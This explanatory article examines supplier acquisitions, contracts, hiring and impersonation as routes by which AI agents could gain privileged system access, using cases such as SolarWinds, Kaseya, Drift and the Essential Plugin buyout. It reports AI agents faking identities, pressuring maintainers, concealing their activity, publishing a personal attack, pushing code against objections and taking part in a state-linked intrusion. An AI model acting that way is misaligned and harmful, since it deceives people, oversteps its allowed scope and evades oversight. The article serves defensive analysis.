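# Corporate acquisitions and contracts as a route for AI agents to gain system access

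## What does it mean to gain system access through a deal rather than a hack?

Businesses routinely give outside firms access to their computer systems. A hospital may pay another company to run its servers, and that company needs an administrator's password to do the work. Computer security deals largely with people who get such passwords without permission, but an outsider can also get one through ordinary commerce, by buying the company that has it, winning the contract to run the servers, or posing as the company that runs them. People have done all three. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now carry out long tasks online with little supervision, which raises the question of whether they could do the same.

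An intruder could steal the hospital's password from an administrator and log in at night. The hospital never agreed to this, the login is probably a crime, and the hospital will change the password as soon as it finds out. An investor could instead buy the company that runs the hospital's servers. The hospital gave that company the password lawfully, the company still exists, and its staff still log in every morning, but they now take orders from a new owner. An owner who wants the patient records does not need to break in, and until someone copies them, the owner may have done nothing that the hospital or the police would notice.

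### Terms

The company in this example is a *supplier* (also called a "vendor" or "third party"), an outside business that provides software or services to a customer. More specifically, it is a *managed service provider* (MSP), a supplier that runs its customers' computer systems remotely. It has *privileged access*, the right to change a system, run code on it or read its protected data in ways an ordinary user may not. Some suppliers have privileged access without logging in. For example, a software company sends new code to machines that already run its product through an *update channel*, and whoever controls that channel can run code on all of those machines.

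Companies outside the computer industry can also have such access. MITRE ATT&CK's *Trusted Relationship*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists heating, lift and physical security contractors alongside IT providers. Customers may intend to limit a contractor to the equipment it maintains, but that equipment can be on the same network as their other systems, and the contractor's connection may get less scrutiny than other routes into the network.

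A *change of control* happens when power over a company, product or account passes from one owner to another. The new owner has to be a *legal person*, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Since one company can own another, the name on the register may not show who is in charge. The *beneficial owner* is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company.

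An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor. An early commercial example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for what it does. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the standard American definition of agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees that the other will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software can be an agent in the engineer's sense without meeting that definition.

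### Who agrees to what

When someone buys a supplier, the seller and the supplier's customers both have an interest in who the buyer is, but usually only the seller gets a say. The seller agrees to hand over the business for a price, and may know little more about the buyer than a name and an offer. For example, The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* recounts how the marketplace Flippa recorded the six-figure sale of Essential Plugin, a set of add-ons for WordPress websites, as a sale to a "strategic buyer", who then planted hidden code in the add-ons. The customers had agreed to let the supplier in when other people ran it, and may not know that those people have gone.

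Control can also change hands without payment. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript code, and *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) lists "ownership transfer" as a method of attacking it, separate from stealing an account. The attacker shows enthusiasm for maintaining a popular package that its author has abandoned, and the author agrees to hand it over without knowing the attacker's plans.

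Being hired works differently, because the customer deals directly with the party that will hold the access. The customer agrees to give a contractor or employee whatever system rights the job needs, but does not know who is really doing the work, or for whom. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group of North Korean IT workers that the security firm Nisos infiltrated. The group relied on AI in job interviews and on a "laptop farm", a place in the United States that houses employers' laptops so that remote workers seem to be in the country.

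An impostor does not need its own agreement with a customer, because it exploits the customer's consent to deal with somebody else, typically a supplier the customer already trusts. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, the equivalent target is the maintainer, who decides which changes go in. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) gives several ways to acquire a maintainer's rights: deceiving the existing maintainers, taking over their accounts, or breaking into their computers. The first is posing and the other two are hacking in the usual sense, although an attacker can combine posing and hacking, as a worker hired under a false name does to some extent.

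### Authorised access, unauthorised use

Someone can have permission to enter a system and still do wrong there. Suppose the MSP's new owner orders a copy of the hospital's patient database. The server checks that the password is valid and that the account has the right to read the database. Both checks succeed, as they should, because the MSP needs this access to make backups. The MSP's contract with the hospital limits what it may do with a copy, but the server has no way to check those limits, so it runs the same command whether the copy is a backup or a theft.

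Alarms for unusual logins will probably not go off, since the login is a normal one. The hospital's permission also will not lapse automatically when the MSP is sold, because the hospital granted it to the company. Somebody has to notice the sale and decide to withdraw the permission.

People can stretch permission in this way without any hostile plan. *It's 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture linked an AI agent to the Pentagon's secure network and then passed data to a website regarded as high-risk. The contractor seems to have had credentials for the network, and the agent used them to get in without a hack.

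### What a purchase requires

A buyer needs four things to reach a customer's systems by buying the customer's supplier.

The first is money, which an agent could be given, earn or steal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) examines agents that hold digital currency and can use smart contracts, programs that release a payment automatically once set conditions are met. The paper points out that well-meaning suppliers of computing power, for example, might sell to such an agent without knowing it was an AI, because the parties are pseudonymous and the program guarantees payment. That argument works best for standard goods. Someone selling a company normally signs papers with a named buyer, so cryptocurrency might let an agent pay but still leave open who the buyer is.

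Current law does not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so the agent needs a company to take ownership or a human to sign. That human may be the agent's principal or someone who knows little about where the instructions come from.

The deal then has to close. Signing a contract and becoming the owner are often separate events, and in between the seller can back out, a bank can refuse the payment, or a government can object. If the deal never closes, the agent gains no access, however good the contract it negotiated.

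Finally, the supplier's technical rights have to survive the change of owner. If the buyer acquires the shares of the hospital's MSP, the MSP remains the same legal person, and its contracts, passwords and accounts stay in place unless a contract says otherwise. If the buyer acquires only a product or a list of clients, someone has to transfer each account and key, and the customer or the platform may have a say. WordPress, however, has no mechanism for reviewing transfers of plugin ownership, according to The Next Web. If a customer learns of the sale and cancels the passwords, the buyer still owns what it bought but loses access to that customer's systems.

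A supplier doesn't have to pay a purchase price, though it may need some money to look like a working business. It still needs a legal vehicle or a signatory, since the customer has to contract with and pay someone, and it needs a completed service or employment contract. It has no existing access rights to preserve, so the customer has to grant new ones, and a careful customer will grant few at first.

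An AI agent that poses as someone else may not need money, a company or a contract, so posing takes the fewest resources to attempt. The agent only has to get someone to act on the false identity, such as by approving a code change or resetting a password. Posing is also probably the easiest route to undo, because what the agent gains may last only until somebody checks.

### Who is in control of the agent

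The same purchase or impersonation calls for different remedies depending on who, if anyone, wanted it.

A person may direct the agent to gain access through a deal. The agent is then a tool of someone with a motive. Remedies include finding and prosecuting that person, freezing the money, and building models that refuse such requests. But a criminal who runs an agent on private machines will not voluntarily install restraints on it.

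Alternatively, a principal may set a lawful goal and the agent may choose the route unasked. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must report back or ask first, and whether it can delegate the work. It also contains nothing about buying other companies. In this case the principal may be innocent and easy to find, so the useful remedies are in how the agent is set up, with limits on what it can spend, sign and send, and a person monitoring it who can stop it.

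During a test, an AI agent tried to gain access by posing as several people. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent timed its fake endorsements to look independent,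 and that its main strategy was social rather than technical. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code.

The incident is good evidence that a model can arrive at impersonation without prompting, but poor evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and no one had told the agent to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, though some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the situation was fictional. AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.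 These measures suit an agent whose operator wants it to behave.

An agent might also act with no principal in control, because its operator has abandoned it or can no longer stop it. Then there is nobody to prosecute or to adjust the settings. Outsiders would have to cut off its accounts, funds and computing power, or refuse to deal with any buyer or contractor that cannot produce an accountable human. This situation is hard to recognise from outside, because an agent that appears to have no principal may still have one. In February 2026 a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an agent named MJ Rathbun, which then published an attack on the maintainer's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, describes an agent "of unknown ownership". The agent's operator later came forward.

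### What has happened so far

People carried out the documented hostile purchases, hires and impersonations, sometimes with AI tools. They did much of this by email, online payment and electronic paperwork. The case for worrying about AI agents rests on inferring from these actions what an agent with the same tools might do. The AISI incident is the closest reported exception, and it ended without access.

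There appears to be no exception for the buying route. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports the closest case, a plan by the startup Skyfall AI to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue. But Skyfall AI has announced its intentions, the startup rather than the AI is the buyer, and nothing suggests that it wants the company for its access to customers.

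One case resembles being hired. Apostol, in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, describes an agent that used the name "Kai Gritun" and proposed over 100 code changes in two weeks, some of which major projects accepted. It then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. Apostol reports no malicious code, but the agent did not disclose that it was an AI, and the maintainers did not know.

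In May 2026, faulty code from an AI agent reached a release of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, the agent used a contributor's account to submit an incorrect fix to the system's installer. A maintainer objected, but the agent kept replying until the maintainer gave in. The team later reversed the change, but two related ones had already shipped. The contributor said that someone had stolen the account's credentials. If so, the agent's access came from a hack, and it then used persuasion to get its code accepted. Who ran the agent remains unknown. Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work holds the human contributor fully accountable, but this contributor denied any involvement.

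## How much access do companies give their suppliers?

Most suppliers have standing access. The customer approves it once, and it lasts until somebody withdraws it. The hospital's MSP would be of little use if it needed permission for every security fix. Standing access can be as narrow as updating a single program or as broad as resetting the password of anyone in the company.

In all of the cases below, the attackers hacked or tricked the supplier or someone who worked for it, and none of them bought a supplier. The cases therefore suggest how useful a supplier's access is to someone who gains control of it, but not how easy it would be to buy a supplier.

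### Software updates

Some machines automatically install and run whatever arrives through a supplier's update channel, and others wait for an administrator to approve updates, but hardly any customers read the code first. The machine does check a digital signature, which proves that the update came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the code is harmless.

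Attackers exploited this gap at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. They got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor, which went out in updates between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates after the attackers had added the backdoor, so the signature was genuine. In December 2020, SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected versions. The attackers went further into only a small fraction of those customers' networks. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in this smaller group. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Russia denied involvement.

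The backdoor stayed secret for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye, itself a victim, investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account and traced the intrusion to Orion. The backdoor had to contact its makers over the internet for instructions. Blocking outgoing connections from the Orion server with a firewall is a fairly simple precaution, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later told Senator Ron Wyden that it would have neutralised the backdoor.

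### Remote management tools

An MSP that looks after thousands of computers normally uses a remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool, which has a small program on each computer and a central console from which the MSP's staff send it commands. The everyday uses of one such tool, Kaseya VSA, include installing security fixes, managing backups and antivirus software, and repairing faults remotely, according to Security Magazine's *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack* (2021). The program needs extensive rights on each machine to do this, and it carries out the console's commands without the machine's owner having to approve them.

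In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in N-central, a widely used RMM tool from N-able, that let them become administrators of a server without a password. *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the security firm Huntress called the result "god-mode" control. Someone with that control could run scripts, change accounts and open remote sessions on the managed machines, including the domain controllers that handle a company's logins. The attackers also set up connections that could keep working after the MSP had removed them from its server. Huntress had seen only one affected organisation among its customers. *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a researcher published more than 30 further flaws in N-central in November, and that attacks began soon afterwards. N-able (2026) objected that the flaws "were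 not responsibly disclosed", meaning it had no chance to fix them before publication.

MSPs also have suppliers, which the MSPs' customers may never have heard of. ScreenConnect, a remote-support tool made by ConnectWise, accepts add-ons from outside developers. On 11 November 2026 an intruder used ScreenConnect to install rogue software on at least 288 computers in 48 organisations within about 90 minutes, according to Otto (2026), in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*. The intruder reached roughly a third of them in the first ten minutes. Huntress traced the activity to an add-on called RMM+, which bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and relied on a shared key. In two versions, the key was blank unless somebody set one. Most of the RMM+ installations Huntress reviewed looked legitimate, and MSPs had usually added RMM+ for one project and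 left it in place. A regular review of unused add-ons would have removed many of these installations. ConnectWise said it had found no flaw in ScreenConnect itself, and it disabled five add-ons across about 400 partners' systems.

Criminals have attacked MSPs in this way since at least 2019, when a gang broke into three or more providers and used their management tools to spread ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays (Dissent, 2019, *Ransomware gang hacks MSPs to deploy ransomware on customer systems*). A customer's own defences can sometimes limit the harm. In an attack through another MSP's remote tool, security software on one customer's network blocked the encryption (Sophos, *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*).

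In the best-known case, on 2 July 2021, a criminal group called REvil exploited a flaw in Kaseya VSA servers that customers ran on their own premises, and sent ransomware to the computers those servers managed. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* notes that, according to Kaseya, there was no evidence of harm to customers who used the version Kaseya hosted. REvil reportedly asked for $70 million for a key that would unlock every affected computer.

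Kaseya already knew about the weak point because volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) had found several flaws in VSA and reported them privately. DIVD says that Kaseya cooperated and fixed most of them, but that the attack came before it had fixed the last, which leaked credentials. DIVD's initial scan had found more than 2,000 MSPs whose VSA portals were visible from the internet. An MSP that had restricted its portal to known addresses would have been much harder to attack, even without Kaseya's fix.

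### How many customers does one provider reach?

Kaseya's figures allow a rough estimate of how many businesses an attacker reaches by taking over one MSP. Security Magazine reports 60 affected Kaseya customers and an estimated 1,500 affected businesses, or 25 businesses per customer. A lower count of about 1,000 businesses, which also circulated at the time, gives about 17 per customer.

These averages are probably too low, because some of Kaseya's customers were not MSPs. They used VSA on their own computers and had no clients for the ransomware to reach. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reports about 50 affected customers, 35 of them MSPs, and up to 1,500 downstream businesses. Dividing 1,500 by 35 gives a better estimate of about 43 businesses per MSP, although 1,500 is the top of the range. The attackers probably reached a few dozen businesses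 through each MSP, most of them small.

Individual MSPs can have far more customers than the average. In *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), Robert Cioffi of Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York, says the Kaseya attack hit all 80 of the firm's customers. This is nearly twice the highest average, even though Progressive Computing is a local business. Providers that serve multinationals or have thousands of clients are much larger.

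The average number of customers per MSP can be far from the size of any actual MSP. Suppose nine MSPs have 10 customers each and a tenth has 410. The average is 50, but someone who took over an MSP at random would most likely reach only 10 customers, while someone who could choose would take the largest and reach 410.

The customers' point of view is different again, because 410 of the 500 depend on the same company. If μ is the average number of customers per provider and σ² is the variance (a measure of how unequal the providers are), then a randomly chosen customer's provider has, on average,

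μ + σ²/μ

customers. In the example μ is 50 and σ² is 14,400, so the result is 50 + 288 = 338. The more unequal the market, the further this figure rises above the plain average. The Kaseya reports give only totals, so nobody can work out σ² from them, and 43 should not be taken as the number of businesses at risk when a large provider falls into the wrong hands.

### Delegated administrator accounts

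A customer can also make a supplier's staff administrators of the customer's systems. In Microsoft's cloud, accepting a reseller's standard request for "delegated administrative privileges" used to make the reseller a global administrator of the customer's whole Microsoft environment, with no end date. The reseller's staff could then create users, change security settings and give themselves access to mailboxes. Microsoft has since moved its partners to a system in which the customer approves specific roles for at most two years. Outside such systems, an MSP may keep a list of its clients' administrator passwords.

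In an indictment unsealed in December 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over the Cloud Hopper campaign. They alleged that the men belonged to a hacking group known as APT10 and worked with China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2014, according to the indictment, the group broke into MSPs' networks, stole administrators' credentials and used them to log in to the systems of the MSPs' clients. Through one MSP with an office in New York, the group allegedly reached clients in at least 12 countries, including a global bank, a mining company and a biotechnology firm. China rejected the accusation, and neither man is known to have stood trial.

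These logins looked like the MSP's ordinary work, so a client could have caught the intruders only by keeping its own record of what the MSP's administrators did and asking about anything unexpected. In May 2022, cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly advised customers to monitor their providers' connections and disable provider accounts they no longer needed.

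Cloud Hopper also shows that an MSP's value to an attacker depends on more than its number of customers. Gately notes that the MSPs using Kaseya typically served local businesses with fewer than 30 employees. If the indictment is right, APT10 reached fewer companies than REvil did, but took trade secrets from some of the largest in the world.

### Tokens between cloud services

Cloud services often exchange data automatically. For example, a sales chatbot can add new contacts to a company's customer database, and a backup service can copy the company's email every night. An administrator sets this up by approving a list of permissions. The supplier then holds a *token*, a string of characters that the other service accepts in place of a password, or a credential it can use to request new tokens. After that, nobody has to sign in, so the supplier is never asked for multi-factor authentication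 (MFA), the extra code or phone prompt that stops many thieves who have only a password.

In August 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, a customer database. Google's security researchers dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and said more than 700 organisations might be affected. The hackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. One victim, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data and replaced them all. An investigation for Salesloft concluded that the hackers had been in the company's code repository between March and June and then reached the cloud environment where Drift kept its customers' tokens.

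The attack worked because Salesforce normally accepted a valid token from any network address. The identity company Okta was also a target, but it had restricted its connections to known addresses and said this stopped the attack.

In a similar theft in October 2026, an attacker obtained the credential of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick, which MSPs use to back up their clients' Microsoft 365 data. The service can reach files, Teams messages and user directories (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). It needs permission to read data so that it can copy it, and permission to write so that it can restore lost files. The credential gave the attacker the same rights in each customer's *tenant*, the separate area that Microsoft gives to each organisation. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential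 opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), this type of credential is stored in the supplier's tenant, so customers could not have exposed it.

It is still unclear how many customers the attacker reached. Microsoft counted attempts on more than 2,250 tenants but did not say how many succeeded. Huntress saw sign-in activity in over 1,000 tenants and apparent success in more than 300. But Huntress's Jonathan Semon cautioned that some of those tenants did not have the application, so a successful sign-in did not always give access to anything (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). ConnectWise said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). That statement does not explain how the attacker got the credential.

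The attacker had also tried to get in without a supplier's credential. IntelFusions reports that on 13 and 14 October, attempts to guess passwords at four law firms came from the same network address. The attempts locked two users out of their accounts, and Huntress saw no successful logins. A day later, the attacker was using the ConnectWise credential to move from one tenant to the next every few seconds. Four firms are a small sample, so the comparison is rough, but one stolen supplier credential clearly achieved far more than guessing did.

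AI agents apparently did some of this work. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) describes ARTEX as a security-testing tool that coordinates a team of AI agents, and reports that Microsoft linked the campaign to Storm-0940 by matching network addresses. Earlier that month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had denied any knowledge of other attacks involving ARTEX. How independently the agents acted is uncertain. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that the company's data is consistent with Microsoft's account, but describes scripted tools that an operator steered. If Microsoft is right, AI agents have already exploited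 a supplier's access on a large scale, although people had chosen the goal and the access was stolen.

### Outsourced help desks

Many large companies pay an outside firm to answer employees' calls about computer problems. The firm's staff can usually reset a password, unlock an account or register a new phone for MFA. A help desk worker might be unable to open confidential files but can still give a caller control of an account, along with whatever access its real owner has.

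In a complaint filed in a California court in July 2025, Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, alleges that a hacker phoned its help desk in August 2023 and that staff at Cognizant, the IT services company running the desk, gave out passwords and reset multi-factor authentication without checking who was calling. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. It says it had given Cognizant a procedure for confirming callers' identities. If so, following it might have ended the attack on the first call. Cognizant disputes the claim, saying that Clorox hired it only for a narrow help desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's "inept" security was to blame for the damage.

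The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) suffered a comparable attack in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in by convincingly impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. M&S stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and initially expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Press reports focused on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran a help desk for M&S. TCS said that none of its systems or users had been compromised. A caller can deceive a help desk without breaking into its computers, so this does not rule out a mistake by TCS staff, but M&S has not publicly said that they made one.

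In both cases the supplier's workers could let people in, and the customer depended on them to do so carefully. Calling the employee back on a number already on file would have exposed a simple impostor, but it would not help if the help desk's own management wanted to let someone in.

### What an owner could do that a thief could not

In several of these cases, the hackers lost much of their access once the supplier noticed them. Kaseya (2021) says it began shutting down access to its software within an hour of the first warning. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token on 20 August 2025, and ConnectWise withdrew Cloud Backup's access to its customers' tenants on 17 October 2026. These measures worked because the supplier wanted the intruder out. If the intruder owned the supplier, each customer would have to discover the problem and cut off access on its own.

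An owner would also be harder to spot. The requests made with ConnectWise's credential stood out because they came from a commercial hosting company, while the service's normal traffic came from private addresses in Microsoft's cloud. Okta's restriction on network addresses worked for a similar reason. The new owner of a backup service could send requests from the service's usual servers, so the addresses would look normal.

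Customers who did find out might do so too late to prevent lasting access. ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, warned that intruders "create other opportunities for themselves to get in", for instance by adding accounts. Microsoft likewise said that changes made in the victims' systems could serve as a backdoor after the original application was secure again. A supplier's owner could make similar changes, so a few days of control might be enough to gain access that outlasts the supplier's contract.

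Buying a supplier also has drawbacks for an attacker. The purchase costs money and leaves a paper trail that a theft does not. The breaches described here are among the most damaging on record, and most suppliers that an attacker could afford to buy would give access to fewer or less valuable customers.

Ordinary sales, however, do pass this kind of access from one company to another. In 2024, ConnectWise bought SkyKick and Salesloft bought Drift, and the buyers seem to have taken over the products' existing connections to customers' data. Cioffi's firm does not appear to have kept close track of such connections. When the news broke in October 2026, Cioffi remembered only that the firm had "touched SkyKick on a couple of projects", and the staff needed several hours to establish that no customer was affected.

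## Has anyone bought a supplier to reach its customers?

People have bought software suppliers and then used them against the suppliers' customers. Most of the known purchases involved small add-ons for websites and browsers, and the buyers generally wanted to spread advertising or scams. Two governments made the largest purchase. There seems to be no record of a hostile purchase of a managed service provider (MSP).

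### Essential Plugin

Essential Plugin is the closest precedent for buying a supplier and using its update channel against its users. A team in India started the business in 2015 and built more than 30 free plugins (add-ons) for WordPress websites, such as countdown timers and image sliders. By late 2024 its revenue had fallen by 35 to 45%, and the owners put it up for sale on Flippa.

Flippa's *From Plugin to Payday*, a promotional case study that the marketplace published in July 2025, puts the business's 2024 revenue at $91,667, with a 76% profit margin. The seller was about to accept an offer when Flippa found a second buyer, "Kris", who offered 30% more. The seller recalled that Kris wanted "the assets, the traffic, the reputation". The sale took six weeks from Kris's first message.

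*Another Wordpress Plugin Business*, a sold listing on Flippa, does not name the company but probably describes the same sale, since the broker, the seller's country and the number of daily downloads all match. It lists the buyer's location as Malta, and its multiple of 2.5 times revenue implies that the six-figure price was about $225,000. Flippa's staff had verified the listing's revenue, main expenses and traffic. Those checks protect a buyer from a dishonest seller, but the danger to the websites using the plugins came from a dishonest buyer.

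Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* reconstructs what happened next. Austin Ginder, who wrote it, looks after about 3,000 WordPress sites. The new owner opened an account at WordPress.org, the main plugin directory, on 12 May 2025, and the old owners made their last changes that week. On 8 August the account published its first release, whose note mentioned only a compatibility check. The release added 191 lines to a module that had collected usage statistics for years with site owners' consent. The module already contacted Essential Plugin's server, and the new lines let the server's reply run commands on the website.

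The buyer left this backdoor unused for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026, the server began sending malicious files. These altered a central settings file so that the website showed spam links and fake pages to Google's indexing program, while everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the normal pages. The spam code looked up the address of its control server in a smart contract on the Ethereum network, so the buyer could switch to a new address if somebody seized the old one.

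The buyer could have done far more damage. Patchstack's *Critical Supply Chain Compromise on 20 Plugins by EssentialPlugin* explains that the backdoor could write any file to a website and so take over its server. On a shop's website, that might have exposed customers' orders and personal details.

InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* gives a total of 400,000 installations. Patchstack's minimum figures for 22 of the plugins add up to 180,000. Both totals count installations, not websites, so a site with three of the plugins counts three times. Many sites with the backdoor never received the spam. In an interview for Melapress' *WordPress Plugin Supply Chain Attacks*, Ginder said that 20 to 30 of the sites he looks after had the plugins but that the attacker had compromised only one.

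WordPress.org was already acting when Ginder heard of the attack, although InfoQ credits him with discovering it. He heard from a client who had seen a warning from WordPress.org on a site's dashboard. Wordfence's entry on the flaw (2026) credits other researchers, and it is unclear who first alerted WordPress.org. Ginder traced the cause. He compared the settings file in eight backups and found that it had grown from 3,345 to 9,540 bytes between the mornings of 6 and 7 April. He then searched 939 saved copies of the site's plugins for the release that had introduced the backdoor, which led him to the change of owner and the Flippa sale.

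WordPress.org closed all 31 of the company's plugins on 7 April and the next day forced an update that disabled the backdoor. The update did not repair the settings file, so sites that already had the spam code kept showing it to Google until someone removed it by hand. Some hosting companies did more for their customers. WordPress.com, a commercial host, found the plugins on over 2,200 of its sites, blocked the attacker's domain and deleted the malicious code, according to Allen's *Inside WordPress.com's Security Response to the Essential Plugin Attack*.

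Little is known about the buyer. Flippa described Kris as an experienced acquirer with a background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling. On 30 August 2025, three weeks after the backdoor was released, the company's domain registration changed to "Kim Schmidt" in Zurich, with an email address at an encrypted email service. Nobody has publicly shown that either name belongs to a real person, or that both names belong to the same person.

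WordPress.org reviewed new plugins but not new owners, and it did not tell users about the sale. A careful reading of the new owner's first release might have stopped the attack, since the backdoor was in code that anyone could download. Since June 2026, the directory has held back every release, currently for six hours, while AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes (Perez 2026, *Automated security review for plugin releases*). On 28 July, this review detected a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 installations before the update system had sent it to any site.

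### Display Widgets

In 2017 a buyer used the same method on Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin installed on about 200,000 sites. Wordfence's *The Man Behind Plugin Spam* reproduces emails in which the buyer offered to "take away the stress" of running it. The buyer claimed to own 34 plugins and to keep each in a separate account, so that a former owner could not get the others removed by "snitching" to WordPress. Display Widgets was no longer a core part of the sellers' business, and on 19 May they accepted $15,000 through PayPal.

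The new owner's first release came out on 21 June. Wordfence's *Display Widgets Plugin Includes Malicious Code to Publish Spam on WP Sites* reports that David Law, a British search consultant, complained to WordPress.org the next day that the plugin was downloading a large file from its owner's server, which the rules forbade. WordPress.org removed the plugin, then let it back in. The 30 June release contained a backdoor that let the owner publish pages on any site using the plugin. Logged-in users could not see those pages, so site owners were unlikely to notice them.

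WordPress.org removed the plugin again on 1 July, after Law raised a privacy problem, and again let it return. On 23 July another user, Calvin Ngan, reported spam and identified the file responsible. WordPress.org removed the plugin a third time but then readmitted it, and the 2 September release still contained the backdoor and fixed a small bug in it. The fourth removal, on 8 September, was the last that Wordfence recorded. The reviewers seem to have handled each complaint separately. Reading all of the code after the first complaint might have ended the problem.

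Wordfence concluded that the buyer was a young British marketer with interests in payday loans, the subject of much of the spam. It relied on the sellers' signed contract and payment record, and on the British companies register, which listed the company named in the contract at the same address. Someone replying from the new owner's email address claimed to have sold the plugin on to a Californian company for $20,000, but Wordfence did not believe this.

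The same buyer had paid $600 for a plugin called Finance Calculator and never changed it. After the news broke, its original author took back control and found no malicious code. A hostile owner can evidently hold a product for months without giving its users any sign of bad intent. Wordfence's *9 WordPress Plugins Targeted in Coordinated 4.5-Year Spam Campaign* attributes spam in nine plugins to this buyer.

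### polyfill.io

polyfill.io was a free service that helped older browsers display modern websites. A site's owner added one line to its pages, and each visitor's browser then fetched code from polyfill.io and ran it. Whoever owned the domain could therefore change what visitors saw without releasing an update for anyone to inspect. This access was narrower than that of a WordPress plugin, since the code ran in visitors' browsers and not on the website's server.

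In February 2024 the company Funnull bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Trend Micro's *「polyfill.io問題」再燃に学ぶサプライチェーンセキュリティ* (2026) reports that the original developer promptly urged websites to remove the link. The internet company Cloudflare offered a safe copy of the service, citing concern that websites would now depend on Funnull. The sale itself prompted these warnings, before any misuse had been reported.

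Many sites kept the link anyway. In June 2024, security firms revealed that polyfill.io was sending some phone users to scam and betting sites, and its registrar suspended the domain on 27 June. Most reports put the number of affected websites at over 100,000. cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* argues that the number was over 490,000, and that the lower estimate came from a search tool that showed at most 100,000 results.

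The United States imposed sanctions on Funnull on 29 May 2025 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* describes Funnull as a company based in the Philippines that supplied internet addresses and website templates to investment fraudsters, whose American victims reported losses of more than $200 million. It adds that in 2024 Funnull bought a "repository of code used by web developers" and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. The statement does not name polyfill.io, but the description fits. The purchase took place in February 2024, 15 months before the sanctions, so a seller who checked the sanctions list then would not have found Funnull on it.

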